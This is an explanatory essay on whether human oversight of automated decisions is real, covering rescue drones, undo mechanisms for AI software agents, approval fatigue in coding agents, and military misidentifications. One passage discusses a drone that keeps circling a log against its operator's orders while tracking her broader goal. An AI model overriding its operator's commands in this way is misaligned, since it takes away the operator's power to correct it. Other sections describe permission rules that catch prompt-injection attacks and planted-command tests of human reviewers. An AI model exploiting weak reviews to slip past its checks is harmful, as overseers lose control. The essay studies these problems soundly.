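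The team must also decide what happens if she doesn't answer. Dropping the blanket anyway is probably right, since wasting a blanket is better than leaving a walker to freeze. Sending people across an avalanche slope should require a clear "yes". The decision is harder when a drowning swimmer needs a float, because even a short wait could be fatal. In Agrawal and colleagues' river scenario, the drone compares the arrival times of the rescue boat and the float, and people can correct the estimate for the boat. The same comparison could set the waiting period, since holding back the float does little harm if the boat will get there first.

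The console should show the remaining time beside the video, for example "blanket drops in 40 seconds", so that the operator knows how long she has to intervene.

### Undo for AI software agents

AI software agents are programs that use a language model to edit files, send messages and run commands for somebody. They can also act on a wrong label, for instance by deleting a folder they have misclassified as "old backups". Researchers published a good deal in 2026 on how to undo such actions.

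Much of this work borrows from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction made of smaller steps, each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems in this tradition. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that an "undo agent" can reverse. POLAR's own method works out the recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before approving the action.

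Such a sequence can fail because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a compensating action may itself go wrong. The paper also warns against blind retries. If an agent orders a part, gets no reply and orders again, it may buy two. It should first check whether the original order went through. A drone team has the same problem when the crew doesn't acknowledge that a sighting has been withdrawn.

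Restoring an old copy can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let a later writer change it in some of the trials, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the saved copy, which brought back the original text but erased the later writer's changes. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third merged the versions, which worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. On the hillside, another operator may have moved a search line since the false sighting, so the system should remove the detour without restoring the whole old plan.

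Designers also need to consider the agent's memory. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting an agent's information doesn't restore the files it has changed, and that after a restoration its notes may describe a state that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working context and environment together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts for the agent to learn from. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that restoration can't recover the computing and time already used.

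It is hard to agree on which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for the effects that are hardest to undo, such as sending information to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in R4. But when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft list, and most of the others were stricter. Much of the disagreement concerned who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A drone team should expect similar disagreements about its own table and settle them before the search.

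The classes can determine when an agent has to ask permission. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, some of which contained attacks. One of their rules treats any tool that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something. It would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. It would also have produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating web page fetches as possible leaks, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Nobody had to answer the requests in the replay, and a person who gets about three every two runs may stop reading them.

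The undo window in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews which steps the system would restore and marks effects that it can't compensate for automatically. This matters for the sense of control because an "undo" button that cleans up the screen but leaves a sent message with its readers makes people feel they have reversed an action that they have no power to reverse.

### Asking when the vision model is unreliable

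Some effects of a classification remain even after a good reversal, so a drone should sometimes ask the operator before it acts. In 2021, Abraham and colleagues proposed that a drone should normally track victims by itself but switch to asking the operator when its vision model seems unreliable, an approach they call adaptive autonomy.

In one example, a drone in falling snow detects a possible victim with a confidence score of 0.43. With a fixed tracking threshold, assumed to be 0.4, the drone would start tracking. But the model's training pictures contained too little snow, so the score may mean nothing. The drone therefore refers the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more pictures.

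The proposal includes two checks on the vision model's reliability. One runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The other compares the weather, light and terrain in the video with those in the training pictures. If either check fails, the drone treats the model as unreliable.

| Confidence score | Model seems reliable | Model seems unreliable |
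|---|---|---|
| At or above the tracking threshold | The drone tracks and notifies the operator | The drone asks permission with a high-priority alert |
| Between the alert and tracking thresholds | Low-priority alert, and the drone carries on | Low-priority alert, and the drone carries on |

The weakness of the bottom row is that a model with little training on snow can underrate a real person as easily as it can overrate a log. A walker who scores 0.35 in a snowstorm would trigger only a low-priority alert, even though there is good reason to doubt the score. The team could raise the priority of these alerts too, but this would interrupt operators more often.

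Abraham and colleagues presented this as a proposal. They had built some parts, including a program that recognises weather in video, but left testing the thresholds and integrating the whole method into DroneResponse to future work. When the project later scored its design options, it considered an alert that lets the operator override the drone's decision about a victim. The 2021 paper is a good model for writing such rules, but it contains no evidence that they catch false sightings.

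### When asking is worth the time

The team can estimate where to set the threshold. Suppose that tracking a log wastes 10 minutes and asking the operator takes 0.5 minutes. Let *p* be the chance that the label is right. If the drone acts without asking, the label is wrong with a chance of 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 10(1 − *p*) minutes. If the operator never makes mistakes, asking always costs 0.5 minutes. The drone should therefore ask when:

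0.5 < 10(1 − *p*)
0.05 < 1 − *p*
*p* < 0.95

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 90 percent of false labels but also rejects 2 percent of real victims, and the team counts each rejected victim as a loss of 200 minutes. With these errors, asking her loses the half minute, plus time for each false label she misses and each victim she rejects.

0.5 + 0.1 × 10(1 − *p*) + 0.02 × 200*p* = 1.5 + 3*p*

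The drone should ask when this is less than the cost of acting:

1.5 + 3*p* < 10 − 10*p*
13*p* < 8.5
*p* < 0.65, approximately

| Chance that the label is right | Act without asking | Ask a perfect operator | Ask this operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 5.70 min | 0.50 min | 2.79 min |
| 0.65 | 3.50 min | 0.50 min | 3.45 min |
| 0.80 | 2.00 min | 0.50 min | 3.90 min |
| 0.97 | 0.30 min | 0.50 min | 4.41 min |

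At 0.80, asking a perfect operator saves a minute and a half compared with acting, but asking this one adds almost two minutes. Most of the added time comes from her rare rejections of real victims, which add 4 minutes per real victim, while the false labels she misses add only 1 minute per log. If the team counts a rejected victim as 500 minutes, as in the earlier override calculation, the threshold falls to about 0.45.

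Training is one way to reduce this loss. Another is to make her rejections reversible as well. If a second drone routinely rechecks the spots she rejects and this halves the average loss to 100 minutes, the threshold rises to about 0.77.

These calculations leave out a lot. The drone has only a confidence score, not *p* itself, and in snow a score of 0.8 may go with a much lower chance of being right. The time needed to ask also varies. An operator with four drones may take several minutes to answer, and a real victim has to wait during that time. She will probably make errors more often as the number of questions rises. The 10 minutes also include only lost search time, not the danger to a crew that climbs to the log.

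Finally, the calculation gives the drone only two choices, but it could also start tracking and ask at the same time, so that a real victim doesn't have to wait for the operator's answer. If the operator can reverse a false label after one minute instead of ten, acting on it first does much less harm. A team with a fast reversal can therefore let its drones ask less often, as long as they still wait for an answer before doing anything irreversible.

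### The Uber crash: a label that kept changing

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 reclassified her many times without telling its operator. Abraham and colleagues based their account of the crash on a preliminary report. The NTSB's full investigation gives slightly different times and explains why the changes were so harmful.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
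|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
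| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road the whole time. But whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It usually treated her as stationary until it had kept a label long enough to build a new history of her positions, and then it changed the label again. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

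The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while the software checked the danger or the operator took over. The car alerted the operator only after this delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator had been watching a video on a mobile device.

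An earlier alert might have helped. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and moving at about 20 metres per second. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 22 metres. An alert then would have left the operator 52 metres, or roughly 2.6 seconds, to look up, understand and start braking. That is little time for someone watching a video, but even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

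Nobody can go through the steps of a reversal in five seconds, and the operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement but no label to correct. A fast machine therefore has to stay safe even when its labels are wrong. It should keep an object's position history when the object's label changes, and it should slow down and alert the operator when the label changes rapidly. Uber made the first of these changes after the crash. It also let the car brake as hard as its limits allowed when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but the company made this estimate already knowing the details of the crash.

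### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

Air-defence crews have to judge an automated classification before they fire, because they can't undo a hit. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The radar screen had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The criteria covered many types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to use, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

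The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed. But they believed a missile was coming for them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They could veto the label, but they had little other evidence to go on. The jet's identification system had a fault and didn't answer the battery's signal. The battery was also missing one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

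False missile labels were likely in that war because friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software recognised all nine attacks and mislabelled only one sortie in a thousand, it would produce nine true missile labels and 41 false ones, so only 18 percent of its missile labels would be right. A rescue drone searching a hillside with one walker and thousands of logs has the same problem.

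Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that a Patriot crew in automatic mode has only a few seconds to veto an attack. They also describe the Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and fired after trying and failing to reach his superiors for authorisation. It isn't clear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, so the software may not have produced the false label. A rule against firing without an answer would have saved the airliner, but it would also let a real missile through whenever the radio failed.

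More time doesn't help if people lose track of which object they are discussing. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, with 290 people on board, four minutes after it appeared on the radar. The crew misidentified the airliner themselves, as the ship's Aegis combat system couldn't identify types of aircraft. But Bode and Watts describe how the system contributed by automatically changing the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, and the captain didn't know about the change. His crew told him that the airliner was descending, when the system showed it climbing. A drone system should therefore give each sighting a number that it never uses again. Otherwise an operator who rejects "sighting 12" may cancel the wrong one.

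These mistakes still happen. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two US Navy jets and fired at them, hitting one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group noticed something was wrong when its legal officer saw friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." A Navy investigation, quoted by Task & Purpose, found the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

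The people in the jet were best placed to know that the label was wrong, but they had no way of knowing that the ship had identified them as a missile, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains. A system should show its labels to the people who can best correct them, and let them object directly. On the hillside, these may be the crew members who reach the log first. They should be able to reject the sighting on the spot, without waiting for the operator to notice their call.

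## Testing whether the operator's control is real

Suppose the rescue team's system passes every test of its written requirements. The drones halt in time, and the system withdraws rejected sightings from every map. Then, over one winter, the operator receives 400 sightings and confirms all of them, even those that show fallen logs. She can override the system and reverse its decisions, but the searches would have gone the same way if it had confirmed every sighting automatically. The requirements tests covered only the machine, so the team also has to find out how the operator uses it during routine work, when most labels are right and the next one is already waiting.

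### Why operators let mistakes through

An operator may accept a wrong label because of automation bias, because she is in a hurry, because she lacks the information to disagree, or because disagreeing gets her into trouble.

Automation bias can be very strong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the last of five experiments, the AI's answer appeared unprompted, much like a label on a drone console. People without the AI declined to answer 35 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 1 percent. When money depended on being right, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. In an earlier experiment with no money at stake, access to the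 AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

The researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, so these numbers measure how people treat bad advice, not how often they receive it. The results are still a problem for a console with an "I can't tell" button, because people seem least likely to admit doubt when a machine has just given them an answer.

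The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. A console that needs one click to confirm a sighting and four to reject it will therefore get more confirmations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that time pressure may also increase automation bias, but only in some tasks.

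Missing information is a particular problem with AI software agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people who approve an agent's work are losing any real part in it. According to a summary of their argument in KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, the reviewer has to reconstruct a long process that she didn't carry out, which can be harder than doing part of the work. She may then rely on poor clues, such as how fluent the text is. Mitchell and her colleagues propose that people write down their reasons before they approve anything important. That would suit the decision to send a crew up a slope, though a tired operator could soon start pasting the same sentence every time.

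Managers' performance metrics may pressure operators not to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among its conditions for real oversight, that overriding must not hurt an operator's career under a throughput metric. If the rescue service ranks its operators by sightings handled per hour, it gives them an incentive to confirm sightings.

### How often people approve what an AI agent does

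The best recent figures on routine approval come from companies that sell AI agents for programming. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

| What people did in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% |
| Rejected a plan that the agent presented | 39% |
| Let the agent run without any approvals, new users | about 20% of sessions |
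| Let it run without any approvals, after 750 sessions | over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted the agent, new users | 5% of turns |
| Interrupted it, experienced users | about 9% of turns |

The top two rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the others from its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93 percent approval rate and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

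An operator who approves 97 percent of requests may still be reviewing them carefully. When nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve nearly all of them. OpenAI replaced the user's approval in its own programming agent with a second AI that reviews risky actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer, which doesn't get bored, still approved 713 of those 720 (99 percent) and refused seven.

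The interruptions are also ambiguous evidence of control. Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in is plausible, but its model classified only 32 percent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

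Anthropic also ran a much more direct test. Its 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

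Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the comparison while making that check the default. The testers were also working in someone else's test environment, and people probably look harder at commands that could delete their own work. Even so, they would have to be much more careful to raise the 13.6 percent enough to make their review a safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review actions that change important infrastructure.

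The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is more encouraging. People evidently push back when they are given a whole plan to judge, though many may have just wanted something different rather than spotted a danger. This is another reason for a drone console to ask a few substantial questions instead of many small ones.

### Why a count of overrides proves little

If an operator's approvals are weak evidence of control, a team might instead count how often the operator reverses the software's decisions. Suppose the drone's software decides 200 times whether a shape is a person and is wrong 20 times. Two operators check its decisions.

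| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reversed | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 9 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Total reversals | 21 | 30 |
| Correct decisions afterwards | 180 + 12 − 9 = 183 | 180 + 12 − 18 = 174 |
| Accuracy (90% without an operator) | 91.5% | 87% |

Operator B intervenes more often, but the search would go better without her. A manager who saw only the number of reversals would probably praise her independence.

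Two rates describe each operator properly. Let *c* be the share of the machine's errors that she reverses and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. If the machine's error rate is *e*, she improves accuracy when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), which means *e* > *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*).

Operator A has *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, so she improves accuracy when the machine is wrong more than 7.7 percent of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.65). If an update halves the machine's error rate to 5 percent and her *c* and *f* stay the same, she will lower accuracy from 95 to about 93 percent. The team therefore has to repeat its test after every major update. It should also look at the two kinds of mistake separately, because abandoning a person is far worse than visiting a log.

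### A test with planted errors

In a real search, nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong, so the team can't calculate *c* or *f* from the log of reversals. It has to measure them on cases where it knows the answer, using planted errors for *c* and labels it has checked are correct for *f*. Anthropic's experiment measured only *c*, so a tester who refused every command would have got a perfect score.

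A fair test for the drone console could go like this:

1. Collect mistakes that the software really makes, such as logs and rocks that it labels as people. Include people whom it fails to label at all. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point with the general public, acknowledges that it tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss what the system misses.
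2. Show each planted error to experienced pilots, with the same console and as much time as they like. Drop the errors that they can't spot either.
3. Mix the errors with many more correct labels, including some that look wrong at first glance.
4. Tell operators that the service runs such tests and what it does with the results, but not when a test is coming.
5. Keep the normal workload, shift length and performance targets, and spread the errors from the start of the shift to the end.
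6. Run everything in a simulator or on recorded video, so that no real crew sets off.
7. After each rejection, check whether the drones and the crew's map changed. An operator who spots the log but whose rejection reaches only half the drones doesn't control the outcome.
8. Use the results to improve the system, and don't discipline anyone over a single miss.

It is hard to keep planted errors surprising. George and colleagues had warned their drivers that they would need to intervene. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their results can't show how a driver would react after a month with no need to intervene. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, which makes the test slow.

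Planting only a few errors also makes the results imprecise. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true detection rate is 39 to 78 percent. If she catches 60 of 100, it narrows to 50 to 69 percent. Most teams will have to pool results across operators to get that many, and should then use them to judge the console and the working conditions, not individuals.

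To separate automation bias from task difficulty, the team can sometimes ask the operator for her own judgement before showing her the label. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes one such measure, which counts how often a wrong output from the system leads a person to abandon a correct first judgement. If an operator correctly calls the shape a log but changes her mind when "possible victim" appears, she had the information she needed and was swayed by the label.

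When operators miss too many errors, the team can repeat the test with new errors and change one condition at a time.

| Change | If operators now catch more, the likely cause was |
|---|---|
| Hide the label until they have judged the picture | Automation bias |
| Pause the search while they decide | Haste |
| Add video frames from another angle | Missing information |
| Suspend the hourly target | Pressure not to intervene |

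If none of these helps, the operators may be bad at telling logs from people in snow, and the team should stop relying on them to do this.

### Measuring the operator's share of the outcome

A planted-error test measures whether the operator makes the outcome better. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome comes from her at all. Their tool is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome *Z* whose possible values *z* have probabilities *p(z)*, the entropy is

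*H(Z)* = −Σ *p(z)* log₂ *p(z)*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The operator's responsibility for the outcome is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H(Z | Y)* ÷ *H(Z)*.

Here *Y* is the machine's classification, and *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after *Y* is known. In the general version, *Y* stands for everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose. Any remaining uncertainty is assumed to come from the person. The operator's share is 0 if the machine's label always predicts the final decision, and 1 if the label gives no information about it.

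Take the same 200 decisions, and suppose that the software labels half of the shapes "person" and that each operator reverses the same proportion of both labels. Half of the final decisions are then also "person", so *H(Z)* is 1 bit. Operator B reverses 15 percent, which gives

*H(Z | Y)* = −0.15 log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

| Operator | Accuracy | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms every label | 90% | 0 |
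| A, who reverses 21 labels | 91.5% | 0.48 |
| B, who reverses 30 labels | 87% | 0.61 |
| Ignores the label and tosses a coin | about 50% | 1 |
| Reverses every label | 10% | 0 |

The measure scores how much an operator influences decisions, regardless of their quality, so B scores higher than A and the coin-tosser scores higher than both. The formula gives an odd result in the bottom row. An operator who reverses every label changes every outcome, but she gets the same score as one who is asleep because the machine's label still predicts her decision perfectly.

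Douer and Meyer modelled an autonomous weapon and a perfectly rational operator, each detecting different signs of whether something is a target. They compared the two on detection sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, her share of responsibility fell below 20 percent, even though she had the final word on every engagement. At more than three times, it was close to zero. Deferring to the machine was rational because it was better at identifying targets. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop versions could also give her the same share, because the model ignores how long a decision takes.

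That last simplification is serious for drones, where an operator may reach the right judgment three seconds too late. The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, so it doesn't suit an operator who is still learning. The weapon example assumes that the operator knows exactly how good the machine is, which real operators don't. The score is also an average, so it can be low even when the operator's rare interventions matter a great deal. With the labels split evenly as before, an operator who reverses one label in 1,000, and saves a life each time, has a responsibility of about 0.01.

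A team can still use the score as a warning. If it is near zero, the operator adds little to what the machine already supplies. The remedy is to give her her own source of information, such as a radio link to the crew, or to stop telling the public that she makes the decision.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the name of a broader standard, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons in the 2010s. As Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, recounts, it is supposed to preserve human responsibility even when nobody is operating the machine directly. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018, with two conditions:

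- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: one can trace the system's behaviour to at least one person, among those who design or use it, with a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not respond to humidity. A rescue drone should likewise change its behaviour when a relevant reason changes. The team can test this by telling the system that avalanche danger has closed a slope and checking that it stops routing people across that slope. The team can then change something irrelevant, such as the operator's name, and check that the system's behaviour stays the same.

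Since the two conditions are hard to build from, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that engineers can work on.

| Property | On the hillside |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate, and stays inside it | Drones may film the search area, but not the houses below it |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the situation | Operator and drone both take "searched" to mean that the camera had a clear view, not just that the drone flew past |
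| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | The operator answers for sightings that she had the time and the pictures to judge |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who know that they are responsible | Each automatic change of task leads back to a named person who set the rule |

Critics complain that the concept is vague and too far removed from real operations, and the properties answer them only partly because they contain no thresholds. The tracking condition also has a weakness where operators are concerned, because the relevant reasons don't have to be the operator's. One influential interpretation, by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, allows a system to ignore an immediate command that conflicts with a more general goal. This makes sense when the command would fly a drone into a tree. But a drone could also keep circling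 the log against orders because its operator's main goal is to find the walker. The system would be tracking her goal while taking away her power to rule out the log. A standard of actual control therefore needs the property about ability and authority, and the planted-error test is a way to check it.

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) found that behavioural data can capture parts of tracking, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. The team also has to ask people what they understand about the system and what they think they are responsible for. Suryana predicts that nobody will ever be able to call a system "fully" under meaningful human control, so a team should use the standard to look for weaknesses rather than to certify the system.

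### Can the feeling of control serve as evidence?

In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) proposes to support this standard with research on the sense of agency. People often feel more in control when software helps them towards their goal, even if it drops many of their commands. Tiebosch takes this as a sign that people experience control when a machine follows their reasons, which the tracking condition requires. If so, a team could use operators' ratings of how much in control they feel as evidence that its drones track their reasons.

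George and colleagues confirmed one of their predictions about how behaviour and ratings relate. The more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions, which suggests that people notice when a machine is working against them.

But the same experiment also found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, which does not fit the proposal well. The studies Tiebosch relies on have a similar problem, because people who felt more in control while the software discarded their commands had less power over what happened. The software's help also improved their results, so their ratings of control may reflect success rather than any match between the machine and their reasons.

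Tiebosch's account is also hard to refute. Tiebosch credits tracking when assistance raises the sense of control. When operators of a construction machine felt less in control because it moved towards the goal by itself, Tiebosch concludes that the machine had failed to track their reasons. That may be true, but nobody measured tracking separately in either case. To test the idea, researchers would have to vary a machine's responsiveness to people's reasons while keeping its success constant, and see whether people's ratings of control change with its responsiveness.

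For now, low ratings are worth investigating because they may reveal a conflict that the logs don't show, but high ratings can't make up for a failed planted-error test.

### The moral crumple zone

An operator with little real control can still take all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

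*De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) reports a harmless example from the researcher Antonio Aloisi. An airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than his flight had seats. Passengers could complain to the staff at the gate, but the staff could only give the two free seats to the first two people on the waiting list, whatever anyone's circumstances. Aloisi argues that regulators like human oversight partly because an auditor can easily check it off a list. Risks that arise in design or management then fall on one isolated person, who often lacks the information, training or authority to deal with them.

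Douer and Meyer would measure how much the operator contributed to the outcome. If her share was tiny, their score would show the mismatch between her duties and her influence, which might protect her from unfair liability and from blaming herself. But the score can't be used to decide who is at fault, because blame depends on what she could have done. An operator who never looks at the screen has a responsibility of zero, the same as one whose screen is broken, even though only the first could have used it.

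Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose matching responsibility to ability and authority. This is more promising because the organisation can act before anything goes wrong, either by giving the operator the time and information her duties require or by assigning some of those duties to a named designer or manager. The danger is that so many people share responsibility that nobody feels it. Putting one person in charge, as US drone rules do with the remote pilot, at least means that somebody is thinking about the whole flight.

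A tougher objection is that some operators really are negligent, and they can use the idea of the crumple zone as an excuse. In the Uber crash, the car's alert came too late to help, but the operator had been looking down instead of watching the road. She was at fault for not paying attention, and Uber was also at fault for relying on her attention hour after hour with no earlier alert.

The planted-error test can help divide the blame in such cases. Investigators could put other trained operators in the same situation, with the same screen, workload and time limit, without telling them what is coming. If nearly all of them catch the mistake, the person on duty bears some of the blame. If most of them miss it, as 86 percent of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command, the organisation was relying on a safeguard it had no reason to trust.
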